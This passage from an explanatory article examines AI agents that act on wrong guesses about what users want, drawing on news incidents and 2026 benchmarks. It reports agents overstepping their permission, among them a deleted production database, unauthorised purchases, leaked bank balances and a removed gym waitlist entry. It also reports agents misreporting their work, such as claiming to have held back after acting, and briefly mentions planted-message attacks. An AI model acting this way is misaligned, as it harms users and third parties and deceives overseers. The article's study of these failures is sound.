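With p = 0.6 and f = 0.8, that is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, and guessing wins again.

| Conditions | Score for asking | Score for guessing at p = 0.6 | Asking wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user can answer | 0 | 0.6 | never |
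| User answers, grader catches every wrong guess | 0.9 | 0.6 | p is below 0.9 |
| User answers, grader passes 80% of wrong guesses | 0.9 | 0.92 | p is below 0.5 |

Asking scores better than guessing only when the chance of a wrong guess that the grader catches, (1 − p) × (1 − f), is larger than the penalty for asking. If the grader misses 90% of wrong guesses and the penalty is 0.1, asking never improves the score. Wrong guesses still matter to the user when the grader misses them. In the last row of the table, an agent that always guesses gets 40% of its tasks wrong, and 32% of all tasks are wrong but counted as successes.

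This calculation shows which behaviour such a reward encourages, but not whether any laboratory uses one. A developer can let simulated users answer the agent's questions, penalise wrong guesses more heavily or reward good questions directly, as some researchers have done.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) scores models on how they resolve ambiguity, penalising wrong assumptions and repeated or irrelevant questions. An unadjusted penalty for irrelevant questions would push models towards making assumptions, so the paper scales that penalty according to how much is still unresolved, on the grounds that each answer narrows the remaining possibilities.

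### The case for guessing

People delegate tasks to save time and attention. If the manager has to answer eight questions about a dinner, it might be quicker to book it without the agent. Questions can also delay the work. If the agent asks about noise levels while the manager is in a meeting, the last table may be gone before the manager answers.

Many guesses are also good enough. Herlihy and colleagues used a model to classify 600 real chatbot requests and found that a little over 23% lacked something essential to a good answer. Nearly all the rest could be answered well without asking anything, even if minor details were missing. Wen and colleagues' agents often did only slightly worse when a question left out only the user's preferences. This is why Zhang, Knox and Choi, who want models to ask more, still prefer a direct answer when it ties with a question.

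A model can also ask too much. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) presents a benchmark that penalizes long exchanges. K2-Think V2 fairly often worked out what the user meant, but it took so many turns that its overall reward was strongly negative. GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible reward, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same model asked for clarification on only 0.3% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions, which suggests that the set-up of their test strongly influenced how rarely it asked.

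Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't ensure that it asks them at the right moments. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, the share of its messages with a follow-up question rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for the human supporters. It asked few clarifying questions, and they still didn't come where the humans had asked theirs.

People often guess too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) studied conversations in which one person tells another, the builder, what to build. When an instruction was ambiguous, the builders rarely asked about it and mostly acted on their best interpretation. Sometimes they were wrong. One builder misunderstood "the same thing" and discovered after starting work that a lot of it had to be mirrored. But the two were still talking, so the misunderstanding could come out during the work,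 whereas the manager hears nothing until the agent has paid the deposit.

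## What has gone wrong in real use?

Most public evidence about wrong guesses in everyday use comes from people who posted about their agent's mistake or told a reporter about it. These accounts can show that a failure happens, and often how it happens, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the tasks that went well. Mint reported that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had collected 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent, but such a list can't give a failure rate either.

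The user is the best source on what they wanted, and the company is the best source on what its settings allowed. The accounts mostly lack a log of the information available to the agent, so the assumption attributed to it in each case is a reconstruction.

### The right action on the wrong target

Shane Mac, who runs a startup from Nashville, used two agents built on Grok Bot, SpaceXAI's always-on assistant. "Personal CFO" could read his bank accounts but couldn't move money, and "Chief of Staff" was linked to his work Slack. His account balances, house project costs, and Netflix and car insurance charges then turned up in a team Slack message. Mac told the story to Katherine Bindley of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose report Mint republished. Bindley doesn't quote his instruction, but Mac wrote afterwards that the agent "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". It had mixed up chat groups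 with similar names.

The agent didn't know which group Mac meant, and it assumed the wrong one. Strictly, it was missing a fact rather than a preference, since Mac presumably had a particular group in mind. But his preference about the outcome was easy to guess, because hardly anyone wants their staff to read their bank balance. Guessing the group risked a lot and gained little, so even a small doubt justified asking him.

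Mac thought he had kept his personal and work agents separate. Read-only access stopped the agent from spending his money, but not from passing on what it had read. A rule that kept bank data out of work channels would have caught the mistake even if the model missed it. Mac says the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem, but Bindley doesn't explain what the team changed.

Shalini Dinesh had a much milder mix-up with Muse, Meta's agent, which was organising her son's 13th birthday party. Two of the invited children had the same first name, and Muse merged them into one guest. It also recognised only a clear yes or no, so it missed replies like "Oh great, see you there". Dinesh knew her son's friends, so she could check the list and correct it.

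PocketOS, which provides a system that car-rental businesses rely on, suffered the most damage. An agent was reportedly working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it deleted the live production database and its volume-level backups. Ji and colleagues attribute the deletion to a limit that the user intended but the instruction didn't enforce.

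The account is short and second-hand, and it doesn't quote the instruction, so the cause of the deletion is unclear. The agent may have mistaken the production database for the staging one, which would be a wrong assumption about a fact, or it may have known the difference and wrongly assumed it had the authority to delete production data. Either way, a developer may find "leave production alone" too obvious to type. Login credentials that worked only in staging would have blocked the deletion in both cases.

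### Approval steps that let the action through

Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco who also spoke to Bindley, uses an agent from the startup Instinct through her phone's messages. After returning a swimsuit, she asked the agent to show her alternatives from the same site. It chose a bikini and sent her a link to approve the choice. Benning says she never approved it, but the purchase went through. She says this happened because the agent sends approval links for credit card payments, and this time it paid with store credit. Bindley's report includes no statement from Instinct.

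This purchase involved two gaps, one about preference (which swimsuit she would like) and one about authority (whether the agent was allowed to buy it). A request to see alternatives doesn't include permission to buy one. The link also suggests that the system already treated the purchase as needing her consent. The harm came from a check that depended on how the agent paid, when it should have applied to every purchase. The agent's guess about her taste did little harm by itself.

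On a trip to New York, Benning had the same agent handle her dinner reservations. It told her it had gone ahead and booked a table for an evening when she had other plans. By her account, the agent had information about those plans, so checking the booking against them would have revealed the conflict. An approval step for purchases might not catch this kind of mistake, because a reservation can be free to make, although this one carried a no-show fee of $50 a person.

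In the third case, which Mint reports in a separate article, Muse accepted a $600 offer in September 2026 for a keyboard that belonged to Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb later realised that he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, but he had expected it to keep asking him about individual offers. Meta says Muse stayed within its privacy controls, but it also promised to make the permission prompt clearer.

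Robb and Meta can both be right, since he gave a permission and the software applied it more broadly than he had understood. Answering a buyer is a much smaller step than accepting a price or giving a stranger an address, and people normally decide these things separately. Giving out the address is the clearer problem. It is unclear whether $600 was a bad guess, because Mint doesn't report how much Robb wanted for the keyboard and mentions an error in how the price was displayed.

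People may choose "Always" because they approve nearly every request anyway, so the prompts are mostly a nuisance. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. But the setting also removes the prompt for the rare request a user would have refused.

### What did the gym member ask for?

The gym case attracted far more coverage, and accounts of it differ. In April 2026, Andrew Bird, who works in the AI business in Melbourne, used OpenClaw, the same open-source agent as Summer Yue, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to book his gym classes. The agent found that the gym's software would accept bookings months further ahead than the rules allowed. For another class, Bird was fourth on the waitlist. The agent reported that it had cancelled the first person's place, which moved him up to third.

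The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, published the story on 10 August. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes the exchange in which Bird asked whether the agent could put him first on the waitlist. The agent answered that it had removed somebody while testing what it could do. The opening of the ABC's report, reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack*, describes the removal as something the agent "was not asked to do".

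Later retellings each gave only one of these two statements. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Bird asked the agent to move him up and it "went further". Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) says he never asked it to remove anyone. Both can be true, because Bird could ask for a better place without asking the agent to take somebody else's.

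The reports disagree mainly about the order of events. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report, puts Bird's question before the removal. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, citing the ABC, says the agent had cancelled the place before Bird asked. The agent either treated "is it possible?" as permission to try or, if the removal came first, acted only on the original booking task. The agent wrote that Bird had moved up "already", which fits either order.

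The order affects how much of the blame falls on Bird. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in The Next Web, objects that Bird asked for something no legitimate feature offered. His criticism of the question is fair, but a receptionist asked the same thing would probably have said no.

Bird's own blog post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, says that the agent *could* cancel other members' reservations, but mentions neither his question about the waitlist nor an actual removal. He has since deleted the post, and he declined to give the BBC an interview. The gym's software supplier told the ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic didn't respond. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists only two reports, Bird's post and the ABC's article, so the many retellings add little independent evidence. Some readers of Schneier's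 blog doubted the story because it came from someone with a financial interest in AI. The agent's messages and what Bird told the ABC are reasonable evidence of the removal, but they don't confirm it.

If the account is right, it was unclear how the agent was allowed to get Bird a place, and the agent apparently assumed that it could do anything the software accepted. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber-security agency, classes this as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. Asking Bird a clarifying question would not have made the cancellation legitimate, because he had no right to give away another member's place.

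The booking software should have prevented this. It blocked members from making reservations or joining waitlists for each other, but it didn't apply the same check to cancellations. When Bird told the agent to undo the change, those blocks stopped the agent from putting the other person back.

Graham Barlow, who wrote TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, now tells his agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. These instructions supply what his request left out, but an agent can lose an instruction after receiving it, as happened with Yue's emails.

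### An order with no gap behind it

Some mistakes that look like wrong guesses about a preference probably have another cause. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* that Matt Smith, an investor, gave an agent a photo of his shopping list and received 72 eggs after the agent put four cartons of 18 in the cart.

Smith called the four cartons of eggs a hallucination, which seems about right, because he says eggs weren't on his list and nothing in the request called for a decision about them. If the list had said "eggs" without a number, the agent would have had to assume a quantity, and four cartons would have been a bad guess. Asking Smith more about his preferences wouldn't necessarily have helped, but comparing the cart with the list would have revealed the eggs immediately. Smith could have made that comparison himself, since according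 to the agent he was the one who checked out.

Smith's exchange with the agent also shows why the explanations agents give afterwards should be treated with caution. The agent first said that it could find no note explaining why it chose four, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. When Smith pointed out that no such line existed, it said that it had added the eggs for no reason. A language model can produce a plausible reason on request without having any record of what led to the action. The same caution applies to the claim by Mac's agent that it had picked the "wrong audience", though this explanation is more believable, mainly because Mac's own account of the similar group names supports it.

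### How the mistakes came to light

| Case | How the user found out | What could be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Mac's bank balances | An employee sent him a screenshot | Nobody can make colleagues unlearn what they read |
| Dinesh's guest list | She checked it herself | Everything; she corrected the list |
| PocketOS database | Not covered by Ji and colleagues | Recovery not covered; the agent had deleted backups too |
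| Benning's swimsuit | An email confirmed the purchase | She couldn't cancel and hoped to return it |
| Benning's dinner | The agent told her about the booking | The restaurant cancelled it and agreed to waive the fee |
| Robb's keyboard | Not covered by Mint | A buyer who has an address keeps it |
| Gym waitlist | The agent told Bird | Nothing; the other member would have to rejoin at the back |
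| Smith's eggs | The eggs arrived | Not covered by Landymore |

Benning and Bird both learned what had happened from the agent. That was enough for Benning because a restaurant can cancel a booking, but the agent couldn't reverse the change it reported to Bird. In several of the other cases, the user learned of the mistake from a colleague, an email or a delivery.

This also biases the collection of cases. A wrong purchase produces a receipt, and a leaked bank balance embarrasses someone enough that they mention it. If an agent books a hotel room with a view of the car park, the traveller may never learn that there was a choice, and a newspaper would be unlikely to report it if they did. The cases that reach the press are therefore unusually visible and dramatic. Most of them also concern facts or authority, while wrong guesses about taste, like the steakhouse, barely appear.

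### Assumed preferences in a 2025 user study

Smaller mistakes of this kind are easier to find when researchers watch people use an agent. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) asked 31 people who had never used an AI agent to try two commercial ones, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, which has since become part of ChatGPT's agent. Each participant had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn from planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk and budgeting $2,000 for personal or professional development. They thought aloud while a researcher observed.

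One participant complained that the agent never asked whether he wanted one bed or two, or a room overlooking the pool or the plaza. Another, an experienced traveller, got basic advice about currency and smiling in public, and thought the agent should have asked if this was her first trip. A third asked for a presentation about bats and got pictures with very little text. He took this to mean that the agent had assumed he was an expert who could talk without notes.

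The hotel room is a clear case of an agent that didn't ask about a preference. The other two cases are less certain because participants inferred the agent's assumption from the result. The agent could have made a presentation with hardly any words because of a belief about the speaker, or because it was bad at making slides. Shome and colleagues don't report how many participants encountered a wrong assumption, and agents have changed a great deal since 2025, so we can't use the study to estimate how common the problem is now.

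Even so, participants were mostly pleased with the agents. Their average scores on a standard usability questionnaire generally fell in the range considered good or excellent. An agent can evidently make wrong assumptions about people and still satisfy them, at least when they are new to it and it produces a plan they can change.

Participants' comments in the study also help explain why users leave preferences out. One said that when information seems obvious to a person, the agent "doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it", and the gap becomes apparent only later. Another said he often forgot some of his preferences while typing a prompt. Many wanted to choose their own flights because their criteria depended on each other and were hard to put into an instruction. For example, someone might accept a stop to earn frequent flyer miles, but only at certain times of day.

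## How often do agents act on a wrong guess in tests?

Tests can show how often agents guess wrongly, unlike news reports, because researchers decide what each request leaves out and examine every run. In tests published in 2026, the share of runs in which agents overstepped or missed what the user wanted ranged from about a fifth to well over half. Much of that variation comes from differences in what each test counts as a failure and how researchers chose the tasks.

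Most of these tests are more about facts and what the agent is allowed to do than about users' preferences, which are harder to score. A program can check whether an agent deleted the right file by comparing its choice with a recorded answer, but there is no such record for the team dinner. The results are therefore better evidence of how often agents guess wrong in general than of how often they guess wrong about preferences.

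### When the target is vague

The best-controlled of these tests is UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues released in July 2026. It contains 69 tasks from software operations, such as deleting abandoned branches (separate lines of work on a program's code), restarting a service or silencing an alert. Each task draws on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. The researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction per task by hand and derived 31 others by swapping phrases, which makes 2,208 prompts in all. The wordings vary in three ways:

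- how clearly they state the intended action, in four levels
- how precisely they identify the target, in four levels, from a unique full name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates
- how far the damage from a mistake could reach, in two levels, from a contained system to a shared or production one

All 32 wordings of a task had the same files, services, tools and correct action. So if an agent deletes the right branch when the user names it but the wrong one when the user writes "the old one", the difference comes from the wording or from chance. After each run, a program checked what had changed in the system against a list of what the agent should have changed and what it should have left alone.

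The precision of the target mattered most. These are the pooled results for the runs in which an agent took some action:

| Outcome, as a share of runs in which the agent acted | Target named exactly | Target at its vaguest |
|---|---|---|
| Right action and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Action on a wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Action broader or more destructive than necessary | 31.4% | 87.0% |

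A run can count in both of the last two rows. The agents acted somewhat less often as the target became vaguer, but the share of runs in which they acted fell only from 70.9% to 59.5%. Multiplying the rates gives shares of all runs, including those in which the agent did not act. Wrong-target actions rose from about 7% to about 45%, and correct, contained actions fell from about 48% to about 5%. The 5% may include lucky guesses, because an agent that happened to pick the right branch got full credit.

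Ji and colleagues concluded from the logs that the agents could use the tools well, but inferred a plausible target from the surrounding files and acted on it without confirming it. The agent picked the steakhouse in the same way, by turning a vague idea of a team dinner into a search term.

Vagueness about the intended action did less harm. Among runs where the agent acted, the share of correct, contained actions fell from 50.9% at the clearest level to 29.4% at the vaguest. If only one object fits the request, an agent can often work out what the user wants done to it. But the vaguer levels also added hints that the agent was working on a production system, so vagueness may not explain the whole drop.

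Even when the instruction named the target exactly, agents went too far in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, so vague targets don't explain all the over-broad actions. Some of those instructions were still vague about the action. The type of system also made a large difference. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4–37.6% of runs in seven of the benchmark's nine areas, such as code repositories and build files, compared with 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring.

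In those two areas, an agent often has to change a mechanism that several services share. An agent asked to silence one alert, for example, may edit a rule that also covers others. Ji and colleagues treat the infrastructure figure as a trend rather than a precise estimate because few tasks contribute to it.

### All runs, or only those in which the agent acted

UnderSpecBench found that agents overstepped in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they took any action, depending on the model and harness. Overstepping means acting on a wrong target, going further than necessary, or both. As a share of all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, the range is 27.0–46.3%.

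| Harness and model | Acted | Right action and nothing more | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of acted runs | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
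| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

Someone deciding whether to hand over a task needs to know how often the agent acts on a wrong guess across all runs, while someone checking a finished job needs the rate among only the runs where the agent acted, because it has already done something. The choice of rate also changes how the models compare. DeepSeek-v4 acted on a wrong guess far more often than Haiku across all runs because it almost never stopped to ask, but when it did act, it was about as likely as Haiku to get things right.

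Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday work. Only one of the 32 wordings was fully explicit, and three quarters left some doubt about the target. Real instructions may be clearer or vaguer on average. Ji and colleagues also turned off user confirmation of each action, so nobody could stop a wrong deletion. They describe their rates as a "lower-bound stress test", but in real use, a human approver and a team's shared knowledge would probably prevent some of these mistakes.

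Codex-5.1-mini sent the user a question in 31.8% of runs with the Codex harness but in only 10.5% with OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness gives the model an explicit way to send questions, and they recommend choosing a harness that has one.

That advice is reasonable, but their figures don't show that the extra questions prevented mistakes. Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in almost exactly the same share of runs under both harnesses, while its correct actions fell from 25.3% to 15.5%. The questions seem to have replaced correct actions and dry runs, in which the agent only described or rehearsed what it would do. The harnesses also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that asking is useless either.

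The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but they responded less consistently to vague intentions. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level of intent, 63.1% at the third level and only 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user means. For the dinner, an agent can easily think to ask "This Thursday or next?", but it is harder to know what to ask when the manager wants the evening to be nice.

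### Larger and newer models

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are both small models, and their results may not hold for large ones. Song and colleagues compared how models do everyday tasks and found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved quite differently. But tests that include larger models still find many wrong guesses.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing piece of information, so that the agent should act in one and decline or ask in the other. An agent passes only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

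Gemini 3.1 Pro did best and got 59.5% of pairs right, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models got 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted right, and 59.1% of those where they should have held back.

Two of the benchmark's eight categories concern gaps in a request. On average, the models passed 51% of pairs when a necessary detail was missing and 39% when the requested action was ambiguous. The best model in the second category, GLM-5, passed only 53.3%. Each category has just 30–39 pairs and each model attempted every task once, so small differences between models mean little. A software pipeline wrote the tasks, but three human reviewers judged 94–98% of a sample to be well designed.

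A failed pair doesn't necessarily mean a wrong action. In the versions where the agent should have held back, the outcomes were as follows:

- In 59.9% of runs, it declined or asked, as it should have.
- In 17.8%, it took no wrong action but didn't tell the user that anything was the matter.
- In 19.7%, it carried on and delivered a wrong result with confidence.
- In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have held back.

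About 22% of these runs therefore ended in a wrong action or a wrong answer, much lower than the scores for whole pairs suggest. The last group is small but may be the worst for users, who are falsely reassured as well as harmed.

More capable models weren't reliably better at recognising when to hold back. Recent Claude and Gemini models were more accurate at this than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models got better at completing tasks but worse at recognising when to hold back, so a developer who tracked only completed tasks would have seen only progress.

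The most recent measurements come from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, published in October 2026. The researchers built 44 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its permission, including the unauthorised forum post described earlier. They created 242 more by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. For each task, they specified what counts as completion and which actions the user had not authorised. The agent was able to take those actions but could always finish the task without them, and a simulated user replied if it asked.

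Four models attempted all 286 tasks in three harnesses, at both low and high reasoning effort: GLM 5.3, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Rates for individual combinations of model, harness and effort level ranged from 10.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 26.6% (GLM 5.3). The overall rate was nearly the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

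Of the completed runs, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, practically the same as the overall rate, so finishing the task was no sign that an agent had stayed within its permission. Some agents took unauthorised actions and still didn't finish. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a quarterly target in its workspace. It searched the user's home directory outside that workspace, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps before finishing.

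The paper goes too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its permission in one of them. The test tasks derive from known failures and put the agent under some pressure to overstep, which ordinary tasks often don't. However, the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed beforehand, so they may have missed others.

The 19.2% also includes cases with causes other than a wrong guess about permission. In some tasks, a planted message told the agent to take the unauthorised action. But such attacks don't account for most of the problem. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with a malicious message and 23.5% of runs with only ordinary pressures.

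Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and the subject of the task. Asking may not have caused it, though, since agents may have asked more in tasks where the limits were easier to notice. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action the agent proposed, whereas a busy manager might just say yes. Even 14.0% is not especially low. An agent can ask about one decision, such as which Thursday the manager means, and still make another, such as paying the deposit, without asking.

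### When more is at stake

The agents in UnderSpecBench were barely more cautious when an action could do serious damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. When they acted, they were about equally likely to get it right (42.4% and 43.0%). Outright refusals rose only from 0.5% of runs to 1.0%.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same files and services in both conditions and may have had less reason for caution than the instruction implied. It also has only two levels, while the other comparisons have four.

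Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. Their judge model classified 63.0% of responses as refusals when the task involved changing something, such as deleting a file, and 62.0% when the agent only had to report information. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, agents took unauthorised actions in 17.9% of runs when the action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it wouldn't. That difference wasn't statistically significant overall, but Gemini 3.8 Flash acted without authorisation significantly less often when the action would cause such harm.

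These results fit the earlier account of an agent that treats its best guess as certain. Such an agent would book the steakhouse whether the penalty for an unhappy vegetarian was 30 points or 3,000.

Some of the worst choices did no damage only because something else stopped them. In the *AgentAbstain* tasks, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried to transfer $5,000,000 from a bank account when they should have held back. GPT-OSS 120B entered "IRS Tax Department" as the recipient. The transfers failed because the simulated account didn't contain enough money. Checking only the final balance would not have revealed these bad decisions.

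In other runs, the agent noticed the problem too late or noticed it and went ahead. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing but still made unauthorised transfers of $500.

### Clues the agent could have found

An agent can sometimes find out what the user needs by checking its environment instead of asking or guessing. *Implicit Intelligence*, published in February 2026, tests this with 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. The phone's mono setting is off, so each ear gets a different channel, and its balance is shifted towards the right. To pass, the agent has to connect the AirPods, turn on mono audio, centre the balance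 and restart the podcast, which pauses when the mono setting changes.

The user mentions none of this, but the agent can read all of it in the phone's settings. A scenario typically has three to five such criteria, and an agent passes only if it satisfies every one. GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models tested:

| Model | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% |
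| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9% |

The margin of error for the leading models is about seven percentage points, so the test can't show which of GPT-5.2-pro and GPT-5 is better. GPT-5.1 is newer than GPT-5 but passed fewer than half as many scenarios. A model can fail a scenario even if it meets nearly all the criteria. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met about 73% of the criteria in a scenario.

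The researchers examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have found the information it needed. Agents often acted on what they saw first without checking the calendar or existing settings. For example, a restaurant agent might search for a table without opening the email thread about last year's party. Agents also turned on the main feature but missed others it depended on, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary.

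The pass rates make wrong guesses look more common than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers selected difficult scenarios. A model revised each draft scenario until another model failed it or the process reached a limit. The researchers then kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything, so an agent with a sensible question had to guess the answer or leave the point unaddressed.

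Deciding what the user would have wanted is hard for researchers too. Two experts had to agree that each unstated requirement reflected a common expectation and not just its author's own. Even so, one requirement in the AirPods scenario is debatable. The agent must centre the audio balance, but the user may have shifted it because they hear less well in one ear. None of the criteria require the agent to restore the old setting afterwards, so an agent could pass the test and leave such a user with the wrong balance.

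Agents also sometimes find a clue and don't act on it, which a harness that makes them search more would not fix. In some *AgentAbstain* tasks, the reason to hold back appeared only after the agent had started working. In 74% of failures on those tasks, the agent had already seen the reason in a tool result and continued anyway. In the dinner example, the agent would read the email about the vegetarians and still book the steakhouse.

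### Assumptions the user can see

Song and colleagues come closest to measuring the assumptions agents make about user preferences in ordinary requests. They had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each, for 4,644 runs. A simulated user had private circumstances and wishes, and could answer questions or request changes. A judge model labelled what the agent did when it lacked information it needed.

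GPT and Claude models, except for their smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions. Models from Qwen and Google more often treated an unsupported value as fact. Across 14 of the models, agents proceeded with a stated assumption in 35.5% of the cases where the label applied. The other 64.5% includes silent guesses, but also cases where the agent asked first, asked while giving an answer, or left out the part that depended on the missing information.

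These labels show whether the user could see an assumption, not whether it was wrong. A guess may suit the user perfectly or be useless, whether or not the agent states it. The labels are also imperfect, since the judge model agreed with the majority of three human annotators in about 84% of the cases used to check it. Unlike the other tests, the study measures what agents disclose when several reasonable answers exist and no rule settles which is right.

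A model's description of its own habits is a poor substitute for observing them. Song and colleagues gave the same 14 models a questionnaire about their typical behaviour and told them not to describe an ideal assistant. In 62.1% of the answers, the model said it usually states its assumptions and proceeds, but the observed rate was 35.5%. In 91.4%, it said it asks the user questions both before and after its first substantive answer, but this happened in 15.9% of actual runs. A manager who asks an agent whether it will mention its assumptions is therefore likely to be told that it will, whether or not it does.

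## Why do these failures go unnoticed?

A wrong guess about a preference can get past every check on an agent's work if none of them compares the result with what the user wanted. Suppose the steakhouse booking goes through a careful system, with a test, a source check, an approval step and a final report:

| Check | What it compares | Why the steakhouse passes |
|---|---|---|
| Completion test | The booking with the request as typed | The team has a table on Thursday |
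| Citation check | The agent's claims with their sources | The reviews really do praise the restaurant |
| Permission prompt | One operation with what the manager allows | The manager is willing to pay a $200 deposit |
| Agent's report | The account of the task with the steps taken | The agent did book the table and pay |
| Manager's glance | The confirmation with what a booking should look like | The day, address and booking number are right |

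None of these five checks covers the choice of cuisine, so adding a sixth of the same kind wouldn't help. By contrast, if five independent checks each caught half of all wrong bookings, only one in 32 wrong bookings would get through.

The citation check can even be reassuring, since Wen and colleagues' research agents cited sources about as accurately when they answered the wrong question as when they answered the one the user had in mind. The permission prompt covers only whether the agent may pay. The agent has already dropped the other restaurants by then, so the manager has nothing to compare the steakhouse with. Even if the manager refused, the agent wouldn't know that the menu was the problem.

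The manager could catch the mistake if the agent's report included the line "I have assumed that everyone eats meat", but an agent that never noticed that it was making an assumption can't write that line. It reports the table and the deposit, which give the manager no reason to check the menu. If the vegetarians order side dishes on Thursday and politely say nothing, the manager never finds out.

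### Tests built on the same assumption

A test can't expose a wrong assumption if its author made the same one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives an example from a personal-assistant agent in continuous use since March 2026. One function looked for a file in three places, and the file was in none of them. The automated tests passed because their sample files were where the function expected them. Part of the system ran without its usual filter for five days, and nobody noticed.

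Wu studied 22 incidents from April to June 2026 in which the system failed while its automated indicators showed no problem. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 other checks, but about 70% of the failures were found when a person read the output and thought something like "this digest looks shallow".

That percentage is a rough estimate. Wu runs the system and classified the incidents with help from Claude, without independent annotators. The collection also leaves out anything the tests caught straight away, so it can't show that tests are useless in general.

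These were system errors, such as jobs that never ran and messages with garbled titles, so the 70% doesn't apply to wrong guesses about preferences. Wu knew what the system was supposed to send, and a missing digest is visible, but a confirmation from the wrong restaurant looks like any other confirmation. The 70% also covers only failures that somebody eventually found.

The way the checks failed does apply to agents' assumptions about user preferences. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the system's audit, as it stood beforehand, could have caught them. It would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the audit had no check for that kind of problem because nobody had thought of it. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15. A developer could similarly add a check for diets after one unsuitable dinner, but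 the agent's next wrong guess might be about noise, which that check would not catch.

Fluent writing can also hide an error. In one incident, a malformed character made a request fail, and the error messages took the place of the notes a model was supposed to summarise. The model turned the error messages into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), and the system sent this invented crisis to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible". A wrong assumption about a user's preference is even easier to overlook, because the agent's confirmation may contain nothing false.

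### What users notice and remember

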